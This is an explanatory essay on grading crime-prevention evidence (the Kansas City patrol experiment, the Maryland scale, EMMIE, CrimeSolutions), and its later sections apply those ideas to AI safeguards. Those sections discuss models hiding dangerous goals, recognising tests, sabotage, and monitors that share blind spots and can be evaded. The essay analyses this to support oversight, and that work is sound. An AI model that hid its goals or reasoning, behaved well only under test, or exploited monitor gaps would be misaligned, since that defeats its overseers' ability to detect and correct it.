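*The Kansas City Preventive Patrol Experiment* (Kelling, Pate and colleagues, 1974) describes how police in Kansas City, Missouri, deliberately varied routine patrols across 15 beats from October 1972 to September 1973. The planners sorted the beats into five groups of three with similar crime, calls for service, income and other traits. In each group, one beat lost its routine patrols, one kept the usual single car, and one got two to three times the usual patrol.

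Some officers objected that the experiment would tamper with people's lives and property, so the department in effect kept a minimum level of protection. Officers still answered calls in the beats without patrols, and special units worked as usual. Staff checked the crime figures every week and would have suspended the trial if crime had risen noticeably in those beats, but it never did. A first attempt in July 1972 had broken down within weeks because the division was short of officers, some ignored the guidelines, and those assigned to the beats without patrols were bored.

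The trial found almost no differences between the three kinds of beat. A summary by CEBCP, a research centre at George Mason University, lists 195 comparisons of crime, reporting and arrests, of which six were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about ten at the usual 5% level. Many criminologists concluded that adding routine patrols in a big city does not prevent crime.

Critics replied that the researchers had not measured how much patrol the beats actually received, and that 15 beats were too few to detect even large effects. In the beats with reduced patrols, a 300% rise in reported outdoor robberies was not statistically significant, because it amounted to less than one robbery a month. Critics also disputed that the assignment was random, and the planners had avoided clustering the beats without patrols.

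Half a century later, Weisburd, Wilson and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the original crime data in *Does police patrol in large areas prevent crime?* They compared only the beats that had extra patrols with those that had normal patrols, and pooled crimes into broad categories to increase statistical power. Their results suggested a modest reduction in crime, about half as large as in studies of patrols focused on small high-crime places. They concede that the findings are "not unequivocal", but the original result was clearly weaker evidence of no effect than many readers had assumed.

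### The Maryland scale

In 1996, the US Congress ordered an independent review of the Justice Department's crime prevention programmes. A team at the University of Maryland had six months to assess more than 500 evaluations of very uneven quality. To compare them, the team devised the Maryland Scientific Methods Scale, which grades a study's internal validity from 1 to 5. *Preventing Crime* (Sherman, Gottfredson and colleagues, 1998) summarises the scale and the team's 1997 report to Congress. The examples below come from that report's chapter on policing, by Lawrence Sherman.

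| Level | What the study compares | Policing example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A programme and crime at a single point in time | 265 police responses to calls in Los Angeles | Faster arrival went with more arrests |
| 2 | Crime before and after, or a comparison group of unproven similarity | The Montreal police strike | Crime rose sharply |
| 3 | Two or more comparable areas, with and without the programme | The Kansas City patrol experiment | No significant difference in crime |
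| 4 | Many areas with and without the programme, adjusted for other differences | Police numbers in 56 large US cities over 20 years | More police, less crime the next year |
| 5 | Areas or people assigned at random | Extra patrols at 55 of 110 Minneapolis hot spots | Up to half as much crime at the patrolled spots |

Each step up the scale addresses another source of error. At level 1, crime may have caused the programme, as when cities with more crime hire more police. Measuring crime before and after the programme shows which came first, but something else may have changed at the same time. A comparison area at level 3 helps rule that out, because outside events should affect both areas. With only a few areas, the result may still come from a chance event, such as the arrest of a handful of very active offenders. Studying many areas makes this less likely. Random assignment also removes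 selection bias, the risk that the treated places already differed in ways that affect crime.

The Minneapolis trial shows how much work a level 5 study can take. The police chose 55 of the 110 street corners at random and gave them two to three extra hours of patrol a day. Independent observers watched both groups of corners for more than 7,000 randomly selected hours. They saw crime or disorder in 4% of the minutes at corners without extra patrols and 2% at corners with them. The department freed officers for the trial by substantially reducing patrols in low-crime areas, with the city council's unanimous consent.

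### From scores to verdicts

The scores grade the strength of the evidence and ignore the size of the effect. To turn them into advice, the Maryland team sorted programmes into four categories:

- **Works:** at least two studies at level 3 or above found a statistically significant benefit, and most of the remaining evidence agrees.
- **Doesn't work:** at least two such studies found the programme ineffective, and most of the remaining evidence agrees.
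- **Promising:** one such study found a benefit, and most of the remaining evidence agrees.
- **Unknown:** everything else.

Sherman and colleagues admitted that this threshold was far lower than ideal for decisions about billions of dollars. They considered requiring two level 5 studies, but that would have left them with very little to tell Congress. A later update by Welsh, Farrington and colleagues covered nearly 700 evaluations and found that 29 types of programme worked and 25 did not.

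The rule makes it easier to reject a good programme than to approve a useless one. Suppose a programme works, but two small studies each have a 40% chance of detecting the effect. Both will miss it 36% of the time, and a reviewer who treats "no significant effect" as proof of failure will then conclude that the programme doesn't work. If the programme is useless and the studies are unbiased, each has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit, so both will show one about once in 1,600 times. But Level 3 studies are often biased, and two studies with the same bias can easily agree on a benefit that doesn't exist.

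*What Works in Policing?*, a later review by the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy for the city of Seattle, uses almost the same categories but relies on the reviewers' judgement instead of a count of studies. The reviewers warn that a statistically insignificant result may reflect poor implementation or a weak test. They still put D.A.R.E., a drug education programme that police teach in schools, under "doesn't work", because many rigorous studies had found little or no effect.

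### Execution, mechanism and transfer

The scale is often criticised for grading a study's design and neglecting how well the researchers carried it out. This is only partly fair to the original raters, who also considered measurement error and statistical power. That may be why Kelling and colleagues' Kansas City experiment got a 3, although its publisher's catalogue lists it as a randomised controlled trial. But the five published levels describe only designs, so a reader who sees a 3 can't tell whether the study was a sound comparison of two areas or a randomised trial that went wrong. A design score can also miss errors in the analysis. In the Chicago police training study, correcting the analysis changed the result, although the random dates stayed the same.

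A design score also gives little weight to evidence about how a programme works. Police departments once spent heavily on reaching crime scenes faster, partly because of weak studies like the one in Los Angeles. In 1977, researchers in Kansas City timed each stage of the response to crimes in which the victim met the offender. Victims took an average of 41 minutes to call the police, and after nine minutes, further delay made no difference to the chance of an arrest. Halving a five-minute drive could require twice as many officers and would hardly help. Interviews about 3,300 crimes in four other cities supported this.

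Both studies scored 2, and nobody had directly tested the effect of faster response on crime. Sherman nevertheless called the evidence strong and considered further tests a waste of money. That seems right, because the studies had shown that faster driving was unlikely to work in the way its supporters expected. Sherman also accepted that abolishing a police force can raise crime, even though the police strike studies had no comparison groups, because some of the increases in crime were far larger than ordinary daily variation.

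The scale also does not grade external validity, which is the extent to which a result would hold in other settings. Sherman and colleagues called this the weakest aspect of their classification, because no standard method exists for judging it. They thought only repeated tests in many settings could establish it, and no programme they reviewed had enough of those tests.

Later randomised trials of police body cameras had conflicting results. CrimeSolutions' *Law Enforcement*, a US Justice Department list of rated programmes, includes trials from Boston, Milwaukee and Australia. In Boston, officers with cameras received fewer complaints and filed fewer reports of using force. In Milwaukee, cameras had no significant effect on either. The Australian programme is rated as having "negative effects" on both. Each trial would start at level 5, but a police chief elsewhere couldn't use that score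 to tell which result to expect.

### Where newer methods belong

The Maryland team wrote its scale before several methods from economics became common in crime research. The most detailed attempt to place them is the What Works Centre for Local Economic Growth's *Guide to scoring evidence using the Maryland Scientific Methods Scale* (2016). The centre, which reviews evidence for British policymakers, keeps the five levels but makes them stricter:

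| Design | Maryland scale | 2016 guide |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after, with no comparison group or adjustment | 2 | 1 |
| Before and after, adjusted for wider changes | 2 | 2 |
| Difference-in-differences with one similar area | 3 | 3 |
| Many areas, adjusted for known differences | 4 | usually 3 |
| Regression discontinuity or instrumental variables | no clear place | 4 |
| Random assignment | 5 | 5 |

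To reach level 4 in the guide, a study needs a programme that was assigned in a way close to random, though not as part of an experiment. Regression discontinuity qualifies because chance largely decides who falls just above or just below a threshold. So does an instrumental variable, which is an outside factor that changes who gets a programme but does not otherwise affect the outcome. For example, if a court assigns cases to strict and lenient judges by rota, the rota can serve as an instrument for studying the effect of prison.

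Difference-in-differences stays at level 3 because its comparison group may differ from the treated one in ways that nobody has measured. The guide has no separate heading for synthetic controls, but they fit its definition of level 3 for the same reason. Level 3 is therefore very broad. A study of California's tobacco programme with 19 years of closely matched data would get the same score for method as a comparison of two towns over two years.

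The guide partly separates these studies by giving a second score for implementation. A randomised trial scores 5 for implementation only if the random assignment worked, people who dropped out did not distort the result, and the comparison group stayed untreated. One severe failure lowers the score to 4, and two or more lower it to 3. A trial of an Irish programme for families fails all three tests, so the guide gives it 5 for method and 3 for implementation. Its untreated comparison group came from another community, its report did not discuss dropouts, and neighbours could easily have shared the programme's materials. The Kansas City experiment might get a 5 for method and a 3 or 4 for implementation, which would be more informative than a single 3.

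The order of the middle levels is open to dispute. *What Is 'Gold Standard' Evidence, Anyway?*, an essay published by Vital City and the Niskanen Center, draws on an analysis of papers in 25 leading economics journals. The analysts checked whether a suspicious number of results fell just past the threshold of statistical significance, which would suggest that researchers kept adjusting their work until it passed. After controlling for journal and field, they found difference-in-differences and regression discontinuity as reliable as randomised trials. Instrumental variables did worse, mainly in papers with weak instruments.

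This finding is a good reason to distrust weak instruments, but it doesn't necessarily contradict the 2016 guide, which ranks instrumental variables above difference-in-differences. The analysis measured only one kind of unreliability. A researcher can report every result honestly and still compare two cities that were already following different trends, so the finding doesn't show that difference-in-differences deals with selection bias as well as a lottery does.

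Sarah Tahamont and Greg Midgette of the University of Maryland, where the scale began, argued in March 2025 that it should be revised. According to the Niskanen Center (2025), which hosted their talk, crime research has adopted so many methods from economics that it has outgrown the scale. The center's announcement doesn't propose new levels. The credibility of a modern study depends on an assumption specific to its method, such as parallel trends for difference-in-differences or a valid instrument, so a useful revision would probably have raters judge how well each study supports its own assumption, instead of giving every study of one type the same score.

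### EMMIE

Another response to the scale's limits is to grade more than the effect. Johnson, Tilley and Bowers (2015), in *Introducing EMMIE*, proposed five questions for systematic reviews, which gather all the studies of one kind of programme:

- **Effect:** did crime go up or down, by how much, and how sure can a reader be?
- **Mechanism:** how does the programme produce its effect?
- **Moderators:** where, and for whom, does it work better or worse?
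- **Implementation:** what does it take to put the programme in place?
- **Economic cost:** what does it cost, and what does it save?

Security cameras in car parks show why the middle questions matter. Cameras might help police catch thieves in the act, frighten thieves who notice them, or remind drivers to lock their cars. Each mechanism needs different conditions. For example, a hidden camera can't remind drivers or frighten thieves who don't know about it. If cameras work mainly by leading to arrests, reviewers should be able to find offenders whom police identified from the footage.

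EMMIE records findings separately from the quality of the work behind them, which reviewers score from 0 to 4 on each question. For mechanism, a review gets 0 if it offers no theory of how the programme works and 4 if it uses data to test and refine one. For cost, it gets 0 if it doesn't mention costs and 1 if it counts only direct costs. A review might score 4 for effect and 0 for cost, so an official could see that it left out costs.

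The scores measure how thoroughly reviewers examined a question, so a review can score 4 for mechanism and still conclude that the supposed mechanism doesn't operate. Reviewers also depend on the original studies. One review looked for evidence that "broken windows" policing, which targets minor disorder, makes residents less afraid and more willing to act together against crime. It found none, but there were too few studies to settle the matter. Johnson and colleagues consider this a general problem in crime research.

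### CrimeSolutions and the Policing Matrix

CrimeSolutions turns study scores into a verdict by formula. Under rules published in August 2025, reviewers give a study 0 if they are not reasonably certain that the programme caused the change. If they are, the study gets 1 point, plus another if it explains what the programme was meant to achieve and another if it confirms that staff delivered the programme as planned. The reviewers then take a weighted average:

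average quality = Σ wq / Σ w

Here q is a study's score, and w is 1 for a randomised trial and 0.75 for any other design. An outcome is rated "effective" if the combined effect is positive and significant, no single study found a negative effect, and the average quality is above 2.1. If the average is below 2.1, the rating is "promising". The rating is "ineffective" if the evidence is high-quality but shows no significant effect.

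The lower weight for studies without randomisation makes less difference than it appears to. If a programme has only one study, the weight cancels out:

0.75 × 3 / 0.75 = 3

A single non-randomised study can therefore earn the top rating. Adding a study that found a benefit can also lower a rating. If a programme is rated "effective" on the basis of one trial with a quality score of 3, and a second trial finds the same benefit but scores 1, the average falls to 2.0 and the rating drops to "promising".

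A small error can change a rating when the result is near a threshold, as an apparent mistake in CrimeSolutions' *Calculating Outcome-Based Program Ratings* shows. In a table that combines two studies, the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from −0.009 to 0.601, which is not significant. The accompanying text uses slightly smaller variances and gets an interval from 0.002 to 0.566, which is significant. With high-quality evidence, that difference would change the rating from "ineffective" to "effective". The page's example for average quality comes to exactly 2.10, which is the threshold itself.

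CrimeSolutions' *How We Rate Programs* explains that newly reviewed programmes now get a separate rating for each outcome, which is a clear improvement. A single rating would hide the mixed results of the Australian body camera programme. It was effective at increasing the number of people officers stopped and questioned but ineffective at increasing convictions, and it had negative effects on force and complaints.

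The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Evidence-Based Policing Matrix* helps police choose among types of strategy and has no overall score. It places each study on a grid by the strategy's target (such as a person, a street corner or a neighbourhood), how specific the strategy is, and whether police act before or after a crime. It rates studies as moderately rigorous, rigorous or very rigorous, grades that roughly match Maryland levels 3, 4 and 5, and leaves out anything weaker. Among the 97 included studies published by the end of 2009, focused strategies that targeted particular places before crimes occurred looked the most promising.

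To enter the Matrix, a study must test crime or disorder outcomes for statistical significance, and it can't compare one neighbourhood with the rest of the city. An evaluation of foot patrols in Flint, Michigan, earned a Maryland score of 3 for comparing 14 beats with the rest of the city. Recorded crime fell 9% in those beats and rose 10% elsewhere, but the researchers reported no significance tests. Taken literally, the Matrix's rules would exclude the study on both grounds.

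### One programme under two schemes

A parole-based programme called RAVEN aimed to reduce gun violence in Rockford, Illinois. It used focused deterrence, the same general approach as the High Point operation against drug dealers. An evaluation found significantly less gun violence and less violence overall than in a synthetic control. CrimeSolutions rated the programme "effective".

Under the 1997 report's rule, a synthetic control evaluation would probably count as one level 3 study, so RAVEN would be rated "promising" on that evaluation alone. The Matrix might not include the study if parole officers led the programme, because it covers only strategies that police mainly initiated or ran.

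The first two verdicts differ because the Maryland team required a second study, even when the first was good. CrimeSolutions defines an "effective" programme as one that "will achieve the intended outcome", which is a strong claim to make on evidence from one city. The High Point approach, for example, seldom reduced crime at later sites. For an official in another city, "promising" describes RAVEN more accurately than "effective".

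### Agreement between raters

There is little direct evidence on how often independent raters agree. Sherman's chapter gives the study of police numbers in 56 cities a 3 in a table but a 4 in the text. The Kansas City experiment received more consistent ratings, with a 3 from Sherman and the roughly equivalent "moderately rigorous" in the Matrix. The three researchers who built the Matrix each coded two-thirds of the studies at first, so that two people could check each one.

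The What Works Centre accepts that experts will sometimes dispute a study's score. It argues that this seldom affects a review's conclusion, because reviewers weigh all the evidence. That is reasonable when there are 20 studies, but when a programme has exactly two studies at level 3, lowering one to level 2 changes the verdict from "works" to "promising".

### Whether stronger designs find smaller effects

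Johnson and colleagues, citing work by the criminologist David Weisburd, note that randomised trials may report weaker effects than other designs. The police chapter of the 1997 report includes a well-known example from research on arrests for domestic violence. A 1984 study, which Sherman scored 4, found that arresting suspects reduced repeat offending. A later experiment, which scored 5, found no effect after six months, and after a year the arrested suspects were offending more often. The studies took place in different cities, so design may not explain all of the difference in their results.

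Weak designs can also hide a real benefit. A review of 36 mostly weak studies found little evidence that hiring more police reduces crime. A stronger study followed 56 cities over time and estimated that each extra officer in a big city prevented about 24 serious crimes a year. The weaker studies probably missed this effect because cities with more crime hire more police, which makes police look ineffective in a simple comparison. Marking down every result from a weak study would correct overstated benefits but make understated ones look even smaller. It is safer to ask why the treated places got the programme and which way that would bias the result.

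## How evidence about AI safeguards is graded and combined

There is no established scale for grading evidence about AI safeguards, as there is in policing. A developer usually writes its own argument that a model is safe enough, and an outside organisation may then review it. METR, one of the groups that examined OpenAI's monitoring, reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026. In its reviews of the February reports, METR assessed each claim separately for the quality of the reasoning, the clarity of the evidence and whether it agreed with the claim. It could therefore agree with a conclusion while finding the argument for it too weak.

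### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". Sabotage here means actions the model takes by itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic could redact METR's review or veto its publication.

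METR agreed with the rating but had two main objections. Much of the evidence that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous hidden goals came from artificial scenarios, and Anthropic had not examined in depth how often the model recognised them as artificial. METR therefore marked itself "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide such goals from the tests. METR also found very little evidence on the upper limit of what the model could do by itself.

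METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. The absence of major incidents has the usual weaknesses as evidence. For example, Anthropic accepted that a model could in principle decide to do nothing noticeable for months, though it considered this very unlikely.

Anthropic revised its report within three weeks, and METR's second *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR now fully agreed that Anthropic's training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals. Both main objections remained, probably because resolving them required new tests, while Anthropic had mostly improved its explanations.

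The evidence on Opus 4.6's abilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, which asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest available answer was "<50% chance", so even 16 such answers would be compatible with a risk anywhere from 0% to 50%. Five people at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant, and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold.

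In its original review, METR (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR dropped this issue from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording. In both versions, METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to show this. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use with no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

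METR's access varied widely later in the year. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the internal version of Anthropic's August report, and Anthropic again had a veto. Anthropic then announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. With broader access, METR agreed in its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

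According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. But its greater access did not give the public more evidence, so readers know more about what METR concluded than why, and have to rely more on its judgement.

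### From "very low" to "low"

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). According to thezvi, Anthropic still thought its detailed argument supported "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain.

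Anthropic did not notice the break-ins during cyber evaluations for months, which weakens every claim that "we would have seen it". The limitations Anthropic lists include the possibility that its models have stronger covert capabilities, and recognise tests more often, than it believes.

thezvi also found a simpler reason for the higher rating. Anthropic rated one component, the risk that somebody deliberately makes a model misaligned, as low. A total can't be lower than one of its parts, so the overall risk could not be "very low" whatever the other components were.

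### Promised and demonstrated safeguards

While METR examined evidence about particular models, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined what twelve companies promise to do about catastrophic risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores each company's published framework on 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

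The criteria call for one threshold for how dangerous a model has become, paired with another for how well the safeguards must then work. For example, a company might promise that if a model gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon, the company's filters will stop a stated share of red-team attacks. Stelling and colleagues found that companies tend to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them.

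Stelling and colleagues score companies on whether they commit to testing a safeguard, not on the results of the tests. They acknowledge that they do not assess how good a commitment is, and that documented commitments may not reflect practice. A company could earn marks for filter tests it promises but never runs, and earn none for an excellent test that its framework does not mention. The scores are therefore not evidence that any safeguard works, though they are useful for holding companies to their commitments.

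### Scales proposed for AI

*AgentStripes*, from October 2026, separates a claim from its proof. In it, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) propose a scale for one released version of an AI agent, including the safeguards built into it. An assessor rates 40 capabilities from 0 to 3 and separately records how anyone knows. A strong safeguard that appears only in the documentation gets a 3 for strength and the lowest grade of positive evidence. The overall score and a set of minimum requirements then determine the agent's level, in "stripes":

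| Stripes | Minimum score | What the evidence must show |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Nothing (a basic capability is missing, or the assessor could not check it) |
| 1 | 12.5 | The documentation covers the agent's purpose, how to run it and what its tools do, and the release contains no passwords or keys |
| 2 | 25 | Six safety capabilities, such as a limit on the length of each run, are adequate as shipped |
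| 3 | 37.5 | The main safety behaviours work in the developer's own runs, with checks against tampering |
| 4 | 50 | As for 3, with more or better-proven capabilities |
| 5 | 62.5 | The safety behaviours work in a published test that others can rerun, or in the assessor's own sandbox |
| 6 | 75 | As for 5, with more or better-proven capabilities |
| 7 | 87.5 | The safety behaviours work in tests by people independent of both the developer and the assessor |

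Naik and colleagues tried the scale on 30 public agents, using only code and documentation. Seventeen got one stripe and one got two. The other 12 got no definite level because the AI judges rating them had not seen the necessary files. When the judges rated the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 results stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when the judges saw a different selection of evidence. The choice of what to show an assessor can therefore matter more than the assessor's consistency, which is a good reason to ask what METR saw each time. Naik and colleagues have not yet validated the levels and advise against using them to approve an agent for deployment.

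*The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, September 2026) proposes hierarchies of evidence for work on bias in AI systems. Its main distinction, between internal and external validity, also applies to safeguards. Evidence of internal validity shows that a system's behaviour comes from its intended design rather than an accident of the data. External validity means much the same as it does in policing research. The hierarchies rise from basic performance metrics to continuous monitoring in live use, and include 16 ways to verify a system. For a filter, the lowest level might be its accuracy on a fixed set of prompts, and the highest might be continuous measurement of what it misses in real traffic.

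### Scores on the policing scales

The table below scores the kinds of evidence in the earlier sections on the Maryland scale and EMMIE. **The scores are this reference's own assessment.** They assume a well-run study and apply to the outcome it measured, which is rarely a catastrophe. The EMMIE scores, out of 4, show how well a review could answer each question using only that kind of evidence. Any question not listed scores 0.

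| Evidence | Maryland | Reason | EMMIE | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record without catastrophes | 1 | One protected system and no comparison | Effect 1 | Limits the failure rate but can't show what the safeguard contributed |
| Rare-event sampling, with and without a filter | 4 | Many queries, identical except for the filter, but no random assignment | Effect 3, moderators 2 | Gives an effect size and shows how it varies by request |
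| Red-team test of a protected model | 1 | No run without the safeguard (3 if the team also attacks the pre-mitigation model) | Effect 1, mechanism 3, moderators 2 | Shows how a safeguard fails and against whom |
| Human uplift trial | 5 | Random assignment, though of AI help and not of a safeguard | Effect 3, moderators 2 | Measures what people achieve, and can compare novices with experts |
| Near misses and blocked attempts | 2 | Counts before and after, when other things may also have changed | Effect 1, mechanism 3 | Traces the steps that remained before serious harm |
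| Planted attacks | 1 | Measures the share caught, with no comparison group | Effect 2, moderators 2, implementation 4 | Shows which stage of the process loses each kind of attack |
| Random audit | 1 | Examines one monitored system | Effect 1, implementation 2 | Can find unexpected misses, but seldom rare ones |
| Stepped-wedge rollout | 5 | Random order of introduction | Effect 4, moderators 2, implementation 3, cost 2 | Measures real work, including false alarms and delays |
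| Synthetic control | 3 | A matched comparison that may differ in unmeasured ways | Effect 3, moderators 1 | Estimates the size of the effect but not its cause |
| Accidental gap | 2 | Later traffic is the nearest comparison | Effect 1, implementation 3 | Shows how protection fails in practice |

The Maryland column is a poor guide to catastrophic risk. A randomised rollout of a blocking monitor scores 5, but the earlier example with eight teams could give a good estimate of the monitor's effect on stray file changes and almost no information about its effect on catastrophes.

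Suppose that 60 skilled attackers who know how the monitor works each spend two weeks trying to get past it, and all of them fail. By the rule of three, a similar attacker has at most about a 5% chance of success. An operator deciding whether to trust the monitor against determined attackers would learn far more from this test than from the rollout, but the test scores 1. Under the Maryland team's rule for verdicts, the monitor could be rated "works" after two successful rollouts but would remain "unknown" after any number of red-team tests without a comparison.

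The Maryland scale suits crimes such as burglary, which are common enough to count directly. It does not grade how closely the outcome a study measured matches the one that matters. It does capture one weakness of the red-team result, the lack of a run with the monitor off. Without that run, nobody can tell whether the monitor or the model's own refusals stopped the attackers.

### What an adapted scale would add

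A scale for AI safeguards should keep the Maryland score and add separate marks for five other properties. One of these is how closely a test resembles the real threat. A planted attack that a model wrote in one attempt would get a low mark, and a replay of a real incident would get a higher one. A test could also earn marks if its evaluators showed that the monitor doesn't react to the style of the planted attacks.

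Another mark should depend on whether the adversary adapts. A test that uses a fixed set of prompts would get the lowest mark. A test by a team that knows the defence, sees each refusal and has time to revise its attack would get the highest. For risks from the AI itself, the equivalent of such a team is a model that evaluators have trained to evade the monitor. METR found that Anthropic had not used training to find out how well Opus 4.6 could hide its reasoning, and recommended doing so.

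Coverage needs its own mark because a good score elsewhere cannot make up for poor coverage. In early 2026, METR advised Anthropic to raise the coverage of an internal monitor for its coding agents from 10% to nearly 100%. If harmful actions are spread evenly, a monitor with 95% recall and 10% coverage catches 9.5% of them. Averaging the two figures gives 52.5%, which is meaningless. A weak mark for coverage should therefore limit the overall grade, as the minimum requirements do in *AgentStripes*.

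The scale should also record who did the assessment and on what terms. Naik and colleagues distinguish between assessments by the developer, by a customer and by a third party independent of both. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR's experience suggests also recording whether the developer can veto publication and how much of the important evidence readers can see. An evaluator with no equity may still lack access to evidence, or have full access but be unable to show its reasons.

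Finally, grades should expire. In *AgentStripes*, a result applies only to the version the assessor examined, and it needs reassessment after twelve months even if nothing has changed. Grades that depend on runs with an outside model also lapse when that model changes. Twelve months is probably too long for frontier models. METR's November review covered models as of 15 July, almost four months earlier. The February report and METR's review of its section on automated research made no claims about Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic was already using by April.

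A strict rule would also discard useful evidence. A small update to a model does not change a network rule that blocks outside connections, so old tests of that rule remain informative. The grade could expire faster for safeguards that depend on the model's behaviour, such as monitors that read its reasoning, than for those that don't.

### Joining weak pieces in a safety case

No single kind of evidence would meet all of these criteria well, so developers combine several in a safety case. Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6 made three main claims: that the model's training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals, that Anthropic's tests had found none, and that the model could not have hidden them from those tests. Anthropic considered none of these claims sufficient alone but thought that together they showed dangerous goals were very unlikely.

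Weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they fail for different reasons. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal. The model then passes three tests. Every safe model passes each test, while one in three dangerous models passes by luck. If the tests are independent, a dangerous model has a 1 in 27 chance of passing all three, so the evaluator's estimate should fall to about 0.4%.

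But there may be a 20% chance that a dangerous model would recognise all three tests and behave well in them. It would then pass all three about 23% of the time, and the estimated probability that the model is dangerous should fall only to about 2.5%. Even a thousand tests of the same kind could not bring it below 2.2%, because there would still be a 20% chance that a dangerous model would recognise them all.

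METR raised this problem with the Opus 4.6 report. Anthropic had examined eight ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe, and its arguments about three of them relied on the same alignment tests. If the model had recognized them as tests, all three arguments would have been weakened. The August report has a similar weakness. As thezvi notes, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities.

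### Two layers with 90% recall

Shared weaknesses matter just as much for the safeguards themselves. Suppose two monitors each catch 90% of attacks, and an alert from either is enough to stop one. It is tempting to multiply the two miss rates, 0.1 × 0.1, and conclude that only 1% of attacks get through. The correct formula is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

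The second monitor's 90% recall is an average over all attacks. The formula needs its recall on the attacks that the first monitor missed, which may be much lower. Out of 1,000 attacks, the first monitor misses 100, and the result depends on how many of those the second one catches:

| Overlap between the misses | Second monitor's recall on the first one's misses | Attacks that get past both |
|---|---|---|
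| None | 100% | 0 |
| As much as chance would produce | 90% | 10 |
| Half of them | 50% | 50 |
| Complete | 0% | 100 |

All four cases are consistent with 90% recall for each monitor, so the two recall figures alone show only that between 0% and 10% of attacks get past both monitors.

Similar monitors are likely to be near the bad end of that range. Suppose 80 of the 1,000 attacks are of a kind neither monitor can recognise, and each monitor also misses 20 of the other 920 at random. Each still has 90% recall, but about 80 attacks get past both, eight times the 10 expected from multiplying their miss rates. Adding a third monitor of the same type would lower the expected number to one, but the actual number would still be about 80.

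Evaluators can measure the overlap by sending the same planted attacks through both monitors separately. If the first misses 100 of 1,000 and the second catches 20 of those, the second's recall on them is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 29%. Between 7% and 9% of such attacks would then get past both. A developer who tests each monitor on a different set of attacks can't make this calculation, however large the sets are.

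To reduce the overlap, METR recommends using several different language models for important reviews, ideally with people checking their judgements. A safeguard that doesn't rely on a language model may help more. If a network rule stopped half of all attacks, including half of the 80 that the monitors cannot recognise, about 40 would get through. The rule would add more protection than a third similar monitor with 90% recall, even though its own recall would be only 50%.
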